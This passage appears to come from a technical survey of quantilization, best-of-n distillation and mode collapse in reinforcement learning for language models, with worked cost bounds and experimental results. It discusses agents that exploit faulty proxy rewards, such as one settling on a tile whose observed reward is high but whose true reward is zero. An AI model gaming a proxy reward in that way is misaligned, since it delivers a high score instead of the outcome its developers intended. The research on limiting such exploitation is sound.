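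An alternative is to make a single random choice for the whole run. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues did this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an earlier study of quantilization over many steps. Their simple agent explores a grid of tiles, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, goes there and stays. In one experiment, four tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and a fifth had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of zero. An ordinary learning agent spent nearly all its time on the fifth tile and averaged a true reward of 0.009. An agent that also randomized each move averaged only 0.11, while the quantilizer averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. The quantilizer's results varied widely from run to run, as expected when each run depends on one choice with a one in five chance of picking the fifth tile.

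Choosing at random among high-scoring policies does not always work. Everitt and colleagues point out that if many of these policies collect their reward from the same faulty state, the random choice only affects how the agent reaches that state.

### Limiting how often an agent reaches each state

A generalization of quantilization to multi-step problems therefore constrains the states that the agent reaches. Let d_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let d_γ(s) be the same share for the base policy. If each state has a hidden cost c(s) that is never negative, then

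Σ d_π(s)·c(s) ≤ M · Σ d_γ(s)·c(s), where M = max d_π(s)/d_γ(s).

This is the original cost bound with states in place of actions and M in place of 1/q. The agent maximizes its proxy score minus a penalty proportional to M. In the coin-toss example, the factor of 100 would appear directly in the state after A, tails and C.

The quantilizer can no longer simply draw from the top fraction, because an agent can't choose how long to spend in each state independently. It may have to pass through some states to reach others. For a finite game with known rules, an algorithm can still find the best policy in a reasonable time. That policy may have to be random, whereas ordinary reward maximization in such a game always has a deterministic solution. The bound assumes harm adds up over states, so if harm depends on a sequence of events, the state has to record the sequence.

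Later experiments support the move from actions to states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained agents on faulty proxy scores while penalizing them for departing from a base policy. In one simulation, the agent gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step barely changes the agent's action probabilities but can push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The base policy had a true score of −72.6 (in thousands), and an agent with no penalty scored −599. With the best penalty on action probabilities, the score was −73.4, slightly worse than the base. A penalty on the states and actions the agent reached raised the score to −47.6, not far from the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true score.

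The penalty on states also did better in traffic control, pandemic policy and a small grid game, though not in every variant. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in the true score. Their most successful penalty, based on the χ² divergence, averages the ratio d_π/d_γ, whereas KL averages its logarithm. It therefore reacts more strongly to states that the base policy rarely reaches, but it does not cap the largest ratio as a quantilizer would.

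## Google DeepMind's best-of-n distillation

Unlike Carey's networks, which learned from small collections of human play, a language model can generate its own training examples. A developer can draw as many samples as the budget allows, score them and train on the highest-scoring ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed this approach in *BOND*, short for best-of-n distillation, and Google used a version of it to train several of its open Gemma models. The method starts from an exact formula for the distribution that the trained policy should match, so researchers can calculate what a perfect copy would guarantee and compare that with the result of training.

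### The exact distribution

Suppose that no two outputs have the same proxy score, or that a fixed rule breaks ties. Let p≤(a) be the chance that a random output from the base model scores no higher than output a, and p<(a) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns a with probability

π_n(a) = γ(a) × p≤(a)^(n−1) × Σ (p<(a)/p≤(a))^(i−1), summed over i = 1, …, n.

The formula adds up n cases, one for each draw that could be the first to produce a. If draw i is the first, the i − 1 draws before it must all score strictly lower and the n − i draws after it must score no higher, which happens with probability p<(a)^(i−1)·γ(a)·p≤(a)^(n−i). In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write the same quantity more compactly as p≤(a)^n − p<(a)^n.

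The first factor after γ(a), p≤(a)^(n−1), is at most 1 and penalizes low-ranked outputs. With n = 8, it is 0.5⁷, or about 0.008, for an output of median rank. The second factor is a sum of n terms that are each at most 1, so it lies between 1 and n. It is close to n when a is rare under the base model, because p<(a) and p≤(a) are then almost equal. It is smaller when a is common, because several of the n draws may then be the same output. The product of the two factors is at most n, which confirms that exact best-of-n has the cost bound of a quantilizer with q = 1/n:

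π_n(a) ≤ n·γ(a) for every output a.

For rare outputs and n = 8, the two factors multiply to 8u⁷, where u is the fraction of base outputs that score lower. The best outputs become eight times as likely as under the base model, outputs near the 74th percentile stay about as likely, and median outputs become one-sixteenth as likely.

### The limit on each output and the average KL

Researchers usually describe best-of-n by its KL from the base model instead, which many papers give as ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 8, that is 1.20 nats. KL is the average of the logarithm of π_n(a)/γ(a), so this value corresponds to a typical increase in probability of about 3.3 times, while the largest increase is eight times. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 has a KL of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Measured by KL, best-of-8 looks much closer to the base model than the quantilizer does, although the two have the same cost bound.

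A similar KL also doesn't guarantee a similar cost bound. In the example with 10,000 equally likely actions, a policy that puts 18% of its probability on one action and spreads the rest evenly has a KL of 1.19 nats, slightly below that of best-of-8. Its worst-case cost is 1,800, compared with 8 for best-of-8.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the usual formula is only an upper limit on the KL. It is nearly exact when every output is rare enough that n² times the largest base probability is far below 1, but otherwise it can be far too high. If the base model has two equally likely outputs, the KL of best-of-8 is 0.67 nats. The KL stays below ln 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The factor of n, which limits how much an output's probability can increase, is also loose here because an output with a base probability of one half can at most double in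 probability.

### Training the copy

A policy that copied best-of-n exactly would make no output more than n times as likely as the original model does. If the trained policy makes some output m times as likely as exact best-of-n does, that output can be up to m·n times as likely as under the original model. *BOND* combines two ways of bringing the policy close to the best-of-n distribution.

The developer minimizes forward KL by fine-tuning the policy on best-of-n winners with standard supervised learning, as Meta did with Llama 2.

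To minimize reverse KL, the developer samples an output from the policy and estimates its rank by comparing its score with those of several samples from the base model. A reinforcement learning update, called a policy-gradient step, then makes the output more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below. The reward is the logarithm of the rank, ln p≤(a), and a KL penalty with weight 1/(n − 1) keeps the policy near the base model. The best policy for this objective is proportional to γ(a)·p≤(a)^(n−1), which is best-of-n without the correction for repeated draws. The DeepMind researchers found that the correction made little difference in practice.

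This reward depends only on an output's rank, so doubling every score doesn't change it. The researchers conjecture that this makes scoring errors harder to exploit. Using ranks would limit the effect of an error that produced an enormous score, but an error that puts a bad output at the top of the ranking still makes that output up to n times as likely.

The full objective is a weighted average of the two, called the **Jeffreys divergence**:

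(1 − β)·KL(π_n‖π) + β·KL(π‖π_n).

Setting β = 0 gives pure fine-tuning on winners, and β = 1 gives pure reinforcement learning. The researchers expected forward KL to spread the policy too widely. They warned that reverse KL, which they call backward KL, "can lead to policy and entropy collapses". This may happen when the policy cannot match its target.

### What DeepMind measured

The researchers compared β = 0, 0.5 and 1 on XSum, a news summarization dataset. The base model was a version of T5, an older Google language model, and the proxy score came from a model that judges whether an article supports its summary. They set n = 8 and estimated ranks during training from 16 base samples per article. Every 500 steps, they estimated both divergences from the best-of-8 distribution using 32 samples.

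Training on the equal mixture lowered both divergences, while training on either one alone left the other higher. The mixture also raised the average log rank of the summaries about as much as pure reverse KL did, and pure forward KL raised it less. The results for n = 4 and n = 16 were similar.

The researchers did not report entropy or the largest increase in any output's probability, so the experiment did not directly test the warning about collapse. The mixture's low forward KL is indirect evidence that it kept much of the variety among the winning summaries, because a policy fixed on a few of them would seldom produce the others. The low KL is weak evidence about the cost bound, because 32 samples would usually miss an output that the policy produces once in a thousand draws.

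Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, measured entropy in a related task. They trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate larger ones on mathematics problems, comparing the models' probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it with all three teachers, whether the training text came from the student or the teacher. Using the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had two to three times the effect. This suggests that reverse KL itself causes the loss of variety, rather than training on the policy's own outputs.

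They also studied mixtures of the two divergences, slightly different from DeepMind's. Early in training, the entropy of a small artificial model fell smoothly as the weight on reverse KL increased. After training converged, entropy instead dropped abruptly at a certain weight. An equal mixture may therefore keep nearly all of the target's entropy or lose much of it, depending on the task and the length of training.

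Zucchet and Linderman prove that when training with forward KL has converged, the student's average entropy exactly equals the teacher's plus the remaining forward KL. An imperfect student is therefore more random than its teacher, but the added randomness does not make it safe. If the extra probability returns to outputs in proportion to their base probabilities, the policy loses some proxy score but no output exceeds the limit of n. If it goes to outputs that the base model hardly ever produces, those outputs exceed the limit even though entropy has risen.

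### One winning sample per prompt

The result for forward KL assumes that the student learns from the teacher's whole distribution. In practice, a developer may run best-of-n once for each prompt, store the winner and train on the stored set several times. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the target of ordinary fine-tuning as a distribution that gives the observed token probability 1 and every other token probability 0. With one stored winner, the best possible fit at that prompt is a policy that always repeats it and so has zero entropy, even though forward KL is supposed to preserve variety.

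The relation between entropy and forward KL leads to the same conclusion. For a fixed data set, it implies that the model's entropy equals its training loss at convergence. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed that this holds closely for the OLMo 2 models. If training drives the loss on the stored winning samples to zero, entropy must also fall to zero.

This loss of randomness may not occur if the model generalizes across prompts, because training on different winners for similar prompts can keep its outputs varied. The developer can also prevent it by stopping training before the model has memorized the winners. Drawing new samples each time a prompt comes up also avoids the problem, and the version of DeepMind's method used for Gemma does this.

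*MusaCoder* (2026) reports a large loss of randomness in a language model trained to write programs for graphics processors. The developers check each program by compiling and running it. In preliminary experiments, they sampled several programs per task and fine-tuned the model on only the best one that passed. The entropy of the model's outputs rapidly fell to about one-tenth of its earlier level. The developers then kept four to eight varied correct programs per task and picked one at random on each pass through the data. They report that this reduced the drop, but do not give the resulting entropy.

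A larger pool only partly helps with the cost bound. In the 10,000-action example, suppose a policy memorizes a pool of distinct winners and picks among them with equal probability. A single winner becomes 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, while each of eight winners becomes 1,250 times as likely. Matching a 0.01-quantilizer by memorization alone would take 100 distinct winners for every prompt.

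*MusaCoder*'s method of choosing the pool also changes the relative probabilities of correct programs. The developers group these programs by structure and take representatives from each group, so a rare approach gets about as much weight as a common one. If one of four groups contains only 1% of the model's correct programs, drawing evenly from the groups raises that approach's share from 1% to 25%. This preserves variety for later reinforcement learning, as the developers intended, but a quantilizer would not change the relative probabilities.

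When a model collapses onto one stored winner for a prompt, the action it settles on is mostly random, because before sampling begins, an action's chance of becoming the fixed choice is at most n times its base probability. Winners for different prompts come from separate draws, so repeating one draw is a danger mainly when many copies of the model get the same prompt.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that generalization across prompts can work well. They fine-tuned four small language models on individual answers to three large opinion surveys, without selecting the answers by score. They then calculated the ratio of how often two of a model's answers to the same question matched to how often the answers of two people in the same demographic group did. Before fine-tuning, this ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three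 of the models. After about 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey.

On the largest survey, the researchers tested 18,270 combinations of question and demographic group, so the first 3,000 examples included none for at least 15,000 of them. The models must have learned the spread of answers from other questions and groups. The researchers also stopped training early, so both safeguards were present. But small data sets could do harm. The fourth model began close to the human level, but its ratio on the largest survey rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before recovering.

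Survey questions have only a few possible answers, so their spread is easier to learn than that of long texts. But the models also moved toward the human level of variety when Skobelev and colleagues trained them on people's solutions to programming problems. Neither experiment measured the largest increase in any answer's probability. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the probability of two answers agreeing differs from the target's by at most the square root of the forward KL in nats. If the target has 100 equally likely answers, two of its answers agree with probability 0.01, so a forward KL of 0.0001 would guarantee only that two of the policy's answers agree with probability at most 0.02.

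### Compounding over repeated rounds

Each training example requires n samples, which takes a lot of compute when n is large, so *BOND* also proposes an iterative version with a small n. The developer distills best-of-n into a policy, makes that policy the new base, called the anchor, and repeats. One round of best-of-n takes the probability that an output scores no higher than a given level and raises it to the nth power. A second round does the same to the result, so two rounds equal one round of best-of-n², and M rounds equal one round of best-of-n^M. Ten rounds of best-of-2 therefore equal one round of best-of-1,024, and they loosen the bound from 2 to 1,024.

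The table below shows exact rounds of best-of-2 applied to the 10,000 equally likely actions. The last column gives the expected cost if the highest-scoring action is the costly one.

| Rounds | Equivalent n | Probability of the top action | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02% | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.08% | 8 |
| 7 | 128 | 1.3% | 127 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.7% | 973 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 81% | 8,057 |
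| 17 | 131,072 | Over 99.99% | 10,000 |

After 17 rounds, the result is score-directed collapse, even though every round copied its target perfectly. Copying errors make the collapse worse. If each round also makes the top action 10% more likely than it should be, the limit after ten rounds rises from 1,024 to about 2,700.

A developer who compares each policy only with its predecessor would see little of this loss. The KL between successive policies is at most 0.19 nats per round of best-of-2, which sums to at most 1.9 nats over ten rounds. But KL divergences are not additive, and the KL from the original base model can reach 5.9 nats after ten rounds.

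On XSum, the DeepMind researchers ran the iterative method with n = 2 and n = 4, updating the anchor every 1,000 steps. The proxy score kept rising, whereas it leveled off in single-round training with n = 4, 8 or 16. The researchers consider not having to choose the final n in advance an advantage. For a quantilizer, this is a drawback because the effective q then depends on when the developer stops training.

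### The Gemma version

For Gemma, the researchers simplified the method further into J-BOND, which draws one output from the policy and two from the anchor for each prompt. J-BOND fine-tunes the policy on the better anchor output and penalizes the policy's own output by ln 16 only if it scores below both anchor outputs. The researchers chose ln 16 so that the average penalty for a median output matches the logarithm of its rank.

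This crude reward gives less weight to differences near the top of the ranking. When an output moves from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th, the expected penalty falls by only about 3% as much as it would under the exact logarithm. The reinforcement-learning half of J-BOND is therefore closer to a quantilizer, which does not favor better actions among those above its cut-off. But the fine-tuning half still favors the better of every two outputs, and the anchor still moves.

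After each update, the anchor moves toward the policy, typically 2% of the way. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this gave the same proxy score as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, but with a much lower KL from the original model. Zucchet and Linderman found a similar benefit in self-distillation, where the teacher is the student with extra information about the answer. Entropy collapsed when the teacher changed immediately with the student, but not when the teacher was a slow-moving average. A slower anchor delays the compounding of best-of-2 but does not limit how far it eventually goes.

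J-BOND also reached a higher proxy score at a given KL than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, at each of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND for the Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1 models. According to *BOND*, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 did better than a comparable model from Mistral on safety and instruction following. The comparison did not measure how varied Gemma's answers were.

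The researchers describe J-BOND's increase in KL as stable and linear. Repeating best-of-2 exactly would produce the same pattern. After the first few rounds, each new round would add about 0.69 nats to the KL from the original model and double the largest factor by which any output's probability has increased. KL can therefore rise linearly while this worst-case factor grows exponentially.

### Later variants

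Several later methods change where the process ends. *Faster WIND* analyzes the limit of iterative best-of-n as the equilibrium of a game in which each policy tries to produce outputs that outrank the other's. Without any pull back to the original model, a policy at equilibrium produces only top-scoring outputs, so if no outputs tie, it always gives the same one. Mixing the original model back in at every round leads to a different equilibrium. The paper replaces this second game with a simpler one, whose solution has the form

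π(a) = γ(a)·exp(w(a)/λ)/Z,

where w(a) is the chance that a outranks an output of the policy itself, λ is the strength of the KL penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This form limits how much more likely any output can become, though the paper does not discuss this. Since w(a) lies between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no output becomes more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as under the original model. The limit holds however many rounds the algorithm runs, but it depends heavily on λ. It is about 100 for λ = 0.217 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.1.

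In tests on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WIND took less computing time than a variant of J-BOND. After three rounds, the model trained with WIND solved 77.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 76.1% for the model trained with the J-BOND variant. On a conversation test graded by GPT-4, the WIND model's score rose from 7.99 to 8.20 over the three rounds, while the other model's score fell from 7.86 to 7.78. These tests measure the quality of answers, so they don't show how close the trained policy came to the exact solution and its limit.

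A more direct way to keep the cost bound is to separate the number of samples from the limit on each output's probability. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) analyzes a modified best-of-N that does this, with a parameter M that controls how far probabilities may rise and N as the number of samples. The ideal version draws from the top 1/M of the base distribution, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The paper's bound on the loss in performance includes a term proportional to M times the reward model's error, much like the quantilizer's cost bound, and a sampling error of order √(M/N). Raising N while holding M fixed therefore brings the method closer to the ideal version without the stronger selection that more samples always bring in ordinary best-of-n.

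Some developers still distill to save time. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) concerns live voice assistants, which cannot wait for several complete answers before they start to speak. The developers take the model's lowest-scoring turns in real conversations, generate alternatives, and train on pairs of the best and worst candidates. They compare this with fine-tuning on the best candidate alone. Because they resample only the weakest turns, the target is no longer best-of-n over all the model's answers, and the limit set by n does not automatically apply.

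Other work has kept the selection step instead of distilling it. In robot control, *FASTER* (2026) found that a policy trained on best-of-N actions did substantially worse than a method that selects among the random inputs from which the model generates actions. It attributes the gap to the scoring model, which keeps changing during training, so the actions the distilled policy must learn to imitate keep changing too.

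*Generative Value Classifier* (2026) compared best-of-N with a fast policy trained directly to raise the estimated value of its actions while staying near the original policy. On one task, the fast policy eventually matched best-of-N's 96% success rate but learned more slowly. On another, best-of-N reached 91% and no setting of the fast policy worked. On a set of puzzles, the fast policy peaked at about 30% and then declined, while best-of-N reached 40%. Best-of-N can choose only actions that the original policy has sampled, but a policy trained directly to raise the estimated value is not limited to those actions, and its effective q can fall to zero.

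Another option is to keep using best-of-n and train the underlying model for it. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) weights each training sample by N·u^(N−1), the same factor by which best-of-N changes the probability of a rare output at rank u. Dai and Du point out that a model trained this way needs only one good answer among its N samples, which leaves room for variety. But best-of-n then limits how much an output's probability can rise relative to the trained model, not the original model. If training has lowered effective q to 0.01, an output can become up to 800 times as likely with best-of-8 as under the original model.

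## Training toward the filtered model with pass-or-fail rewards

Best-of-n favors higher-ranked outputs even among the best ones, so distilling it repeatedly ends in maximization. A quantilizer treats all actions above its cut-off alike, which makes it a simpler training target. To construct this target, we mark every action in the top fraction q of the base distribution as acceptable, drop the rest, and divide each remaining probability γ(a) by q so that they sum to 1. Each acceptable action then has the same probability as under the quantilizer, except for one that straddles the cut-off. The result is a **filtered model**, which is the base distribution restricted to acceptable outputs and rescaled, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

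Developers already train language models toward something similar. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can give each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and reinforcement learning then raises the share of correct answers. The filtered model is the base model restricted to correct answers. Each correct answer becomes more likely by the same factor, so the filtered model's effective q equals the base model's success rate, which varies between problems. On a problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts, effective q is 0.001. A quantilizer avoids this variation by setting a separate cut-off for each prompt. Distilling a quantilizer with pass-or-fail rewards also requires separate cut-offs, because a single score threshold might accept half the outputs for one prompt and almost none for another.

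### What the reward and the KL penalty select

A policy can reach a 100% pass rate without resembling the filtered model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from the fact that plain reward maximization does not distinguish among policies that give only acceptable outputs. In the example with 10,000 equally likely actions, suppose the top 100 are acceptable. The exact quantilizer and a policy that always takes the same one of those 100 both earn an average reward of 1, but their worst-case costs are 100 and 10,000, respectively.

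A KL penalty breaks the tie. Let v(a) be 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for any other, and suppose that training maximizes the average of v minus λ·KL(π‖γ). The best possible policy is

π_λ(a) = γ(a)·exp(v(a)/λ)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. All acceptable outputs gain by the same factor, so they keep their relative base probabilities. As λ approaches zero, the share of unacceptable outputs vanishes and π_λ approaches the filtered model, which has the lowest KL from the base of any policy that always passes.

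This optimum satisfies the quantilizer's cost bound at every λ. If π_λ passes with probability μ, each acceptable output is μ/q times as likely as under the base, so the effective q is q/μ, which is at least q. For q = 0.01, a 90% pass rate requires a λ of about 0.15 and gives an effective q of 0.011. Dymetman points out that the same λ produces different pass rates for different base models. A 90% pass rate requires a λ of 0.23 if the base passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time.

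Training cannot use reverse KL to target the filtered model itself, because that model gives unacceptable outputs a probability of exactly zero. The divergence is infinite for any policy that can produce an unacceptable output, however rarely, and every ordinary language model can. Training can target π_λ instead. With q = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the forward KL from the filtered model to π_λ is only 0.0045 nats, so a policy that matched π_λ would be nearly as good as the quantilizer.

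Dymetman's main concern is that the trained model may be unable to match the filtered model. A language model writes one token at a time, so to reproduce the filtered model, its probabilities at each token would have to account for how likely each continuation is to pass. For some simple checkers, no model of this kind can do this. Memorizing a single acceptable output is much easier, since the model needs only one next token at each step.

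A weak penalty then favors memorization. Policy B does better than policy A if

μ_B − μ_A > λ·[KL(B‖γ) − KL(A‖γ)].

As λ shrinks, a smaller advantage in pass rate outweighs a given difference in KL. Suppose that in the 10,000-action example a model can either spread its choices evenly over the acceptable actions but fail 1% of the time, or always take one acceptable action. Their KLs from the base are 4.50 and 9.21 nats. With λ = 0.1, the first option's lower KL adds 0.47 to its relative score, far more than the 0.01 it loses to failures. With λ = 0.001, the lower KL adds less than 0.005, so always taking one action scores higher. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used λ = 0.001 for its R1 reasoning model.

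### Dymetman's two small examples

Dymetman illustrates the ranking with five outputs whose base probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are acceptable. The table compares four candidate policies, with KL in nats.

| Policy | Probabilities | Pass rate | KL to base | Effective q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
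| Close to the filtered model | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 93% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Concentrated | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Always the first output | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.30 | 0.10 |

If the model can represent the filtered model, that policy does best at small λ. If it can't, the policy close to the filtered model does best until λ falls to about 0.064. Below that, the concentrated policy does best until λ reaches about 0.019, after which always giving the first output does best. Weakening the penalty therefore raises the best available policy's pass rate from 93% to 100% while lowering its effective q from 0.54 to 0.10.

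Dymetman chose these candidate policies by hand, so the example shows how the objective ranks policies, not which ones training would find. Always giving the first output is also an unusually bad form of collapse. Always giving the second would score higher, with an effective q of 0.22, because the penalty for always giving one output is smallest when the base model already favors it.

Dymetman also trained a very small model whose outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The checker accepts the nine of the 27 possible sequences whose first and last tokens match. The base model chooses each token using all the earlier ones, and about 35% of its outputs pass. The trained policy chooses each token using only the previous one. Its third token cannot depend directly on the first, so it cannot represent the filtered model, which has an entropy of about 2.0 nats.

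| λ | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, the rest over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000: 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

A policy that sees only the previous token can pass reliably by repeating it. At λ = 0.2 the policy repeats each of the three tokens, and at lower values it settles on repeating just one. It stops producing the other six acceptable sequences, which have about 49% of the probability under the filtered model. The three repeated sequences together have about 18% of the base probability, so a policy that produces only one of them has an effective q below 0.18, compared with 0.35 for the filtered model. Dymetman found the same pattern with eight randomly generated base models.

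When Dymetman trained the same kind of policy by minimizing forward KL instead, its divergence from the filtered model was about 1.0 nat, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy. But this policy passed only 39% of the time, hardly more than the base. Because the model was so limited, keeping the variety meant giving up nearly all the benefit of selection.

### Collapse in the objective's own optimum

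A model that can represent its target may still end up with little variety, if the target itself has little. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make this argument about the best policy under a KL penalty. For rewards R of any size, the relative probability of two outputs under that policy is

π_λ(a)/π_λ(b) = (γ(a)/γ(b))·exp((R(a) − R(b))/λ).

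If two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, perfect training with λ = 0.001 makes the higher-reward one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Even perfect training on a graded proxy score would therefore produce something close to a maximizer. Someone distilling a quantilizer can avoid this by first converting the scores to pass or fail.

When two rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1 and the outputs keep their relative base probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as another cause of collapse, because a correct answer that is rare under the base model stays rare compared with a common one, however weak the penalty. They want every high-reward output to have a high probability, whereas a quantilizer must preserve the base ratios. If the base model gives one acceptable answer 99 times as often as all the others combined, the filtered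 model does too. The filtered model has then collapsed by their standard but still satisfies the cost bound.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds a bonus to acceptable outputs that are rare under the base, just large enough to make all acceptable outputs equally likely at the optimum. In the five-output example, each acceptable output would get a third of the probability, which would raise entropy from 1.05 nats under the filtered model to 1.10 but lower effective q from 0.50 to 0.30. Effective q can fall much further when some acceptable outputs are very rare. If there are 100 acceptable outputs and the base produces one of them once in a billion draws, equal probabilities make that output ten million times as likely as it was under the base.

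MARA preserves variety. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model favored. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers nearly equally often. On creative questions, a model trained with one version of MARA averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 for a model trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1.

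### Collapse during training

In the experiment with 1 and 2, both answers earn the same reward, so a perfectly trained policy would give them in the same ratio as the base model. Unless the base model already gave 1 almost every time, something besides the optimum must have driven the policies to a single answer.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an explanation based on how the policy changes during training. They consider a policy with one adjustable number per output, trained by exact gradient steps on the average reward. The relative probability of two outputs changes at the rate

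d/dt ln(π(a)/π(b)) = π(a)·A(a) − π(b)·A(b),

where A(a) is the reward of output a minus the current average reward. If two outputs earn the same above-average reward, the more likely one gets the larger update. It becomes more likely still, and its next update is larger again. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the equation implies that the collapse slows as the pass rate approaches 100%, because an acceptable output then earns barely more than the average reward and the updates shrink. For example, suppose two acceptable outputs start at 30% and 20%, and a single unacceptable one at 50%. The filtered model would have the acceptable outputs at 60% and 40%. By the time the pass rate reaches 99%, training has moved them to about 82% and 17%, and at 99.9% they are at about 93% and 7%. Effective q is then 0.32, down from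 the filtered model's 0.50.

A KL penalty changes the endpoint of training to π_λ, the only policy at which the updates to all outputs are zero. This policy keeps the ratio of 60 to 40. Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty as merely opposing the pressure to collapse, which is fair for a short training run with λ = 0.001 but not for exact training that has converged.

Their remedy, **inverse probability scaling**, divides each output's reward by its current probability. This cancels the advantage of common outputs, so training converges to a policy in which each output's probability is proportional to its reward. They tested it on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning tasks for which researchers can list every valid answer. Models trained with the scaling produced 44% of the valid answers to causal-inference problems, compared with 16% for GRPO. The figures were 90% and 32% for three-dimensional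 reconstruction, and 61% and 9.5% for a task on Boolean programs.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the scaling aims to make all acceptable outputs equally probable, as MARA does, so it has the same drawback for a quantilizer. With graded rewards, the base distribution has no influence on the target. The method also estimates an output's probability from how often it appears in a small group of samples. Long samples rarely match, so they all get the same scaling, which then has little or no effect. A developer would first have to decide which outputs count as the same.

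### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts attribute collapse to different causes, and their remedies aim for different distributions. The last column lists the effective q of each target distribution in the five-output example.

| Account | Cause of collapse | Target of the remedy | Effective q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dymetman | Reverse KL, with a model that cannot match its target | Filtered model | 0.50 |
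| GX-Chen and colleagues | The best policy under the objective | Equal probability for each acceptable output | 0.30 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Larger updates for outputs that are already common | Probability proportional to reward | 0.30 |

Dymetman's explanation is unlikely to apply to the choice between 1 and 2, because a language model can surely represent any mixture of two one-digit answers. The optimum explains why most runs favored 1, but not why they stopped producing 2. The most likely cause is therefore the course of training, with its feedback and sampling noise.

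One of Dymetman's checks supports this reading. When the small policy conditioned on all the earlier tokens, and so could represent the filtered model, it still collapsed at low λ. The strong early pressure to pass drove it toward a single output before it got near the filtered model. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse. A developer could therefore weaken the penalty gradually, with little extra computation.

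With graded scores and a weak penalty, however, the best policy is close to a maximizer, so better training would make the collapse more complete. For long outputs such as proofs, all three causes may act together.

Many software implementations do not optimize the objective that these accounts analyze. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the way GRPO includes the KL penalty gives biased gradients. In another common arrangement, the penalty's average gradient is zero, so on average it does not keep the policy near the base. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in effect penalize the forward KL from the base to the policy. They show that the best policy under that penalty also preserves the base ratios among equally rewarded outputs. But that policy can give probability to high-reward outputs that the base never produces, in which case effective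 q is zero.

Huang and colleagues tested a working penalty on a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the model until its accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked, then used that best version as the reference model and continued training with penalties of different strengths, λ. Stronger penalties sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly, a sign that the policy was still losing solutions that the reference model would give. Values of λ up to 0.1 only delayed the decline in accuracy, while λ = 1 prevented both decline and improvement.

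The remedy adds one correct answer from the reference model to each group of training samples. Drawing from the reference model until an answer passes gives an exact sample from its filtered model, so training on these examples helps the policy retain solutions it might otherwise stop producing. The method can periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, but this weakens the guarantee relative to the original model, as a moving anchor does in *BOND*.

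### Other divergences

Inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward by the output's current probability, needs a small change to suit a quantilizer. If the reward is also multiplied by the output's base probability, training settles at the filtered model.

Training on forward KL to the filtered model does this, and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) builds a family of methods around it. Dymetman co-wrote the paper, so the two works are not independent.

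Their method uses α-divergences, which run from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. (*BOND*'s Jeffreys divergence is another way of combining the two.) Let p be the filtered model. Each sampled output earns the reward

(p(a)/π(a))^(1−α) − 1, up to a maximum of 10.
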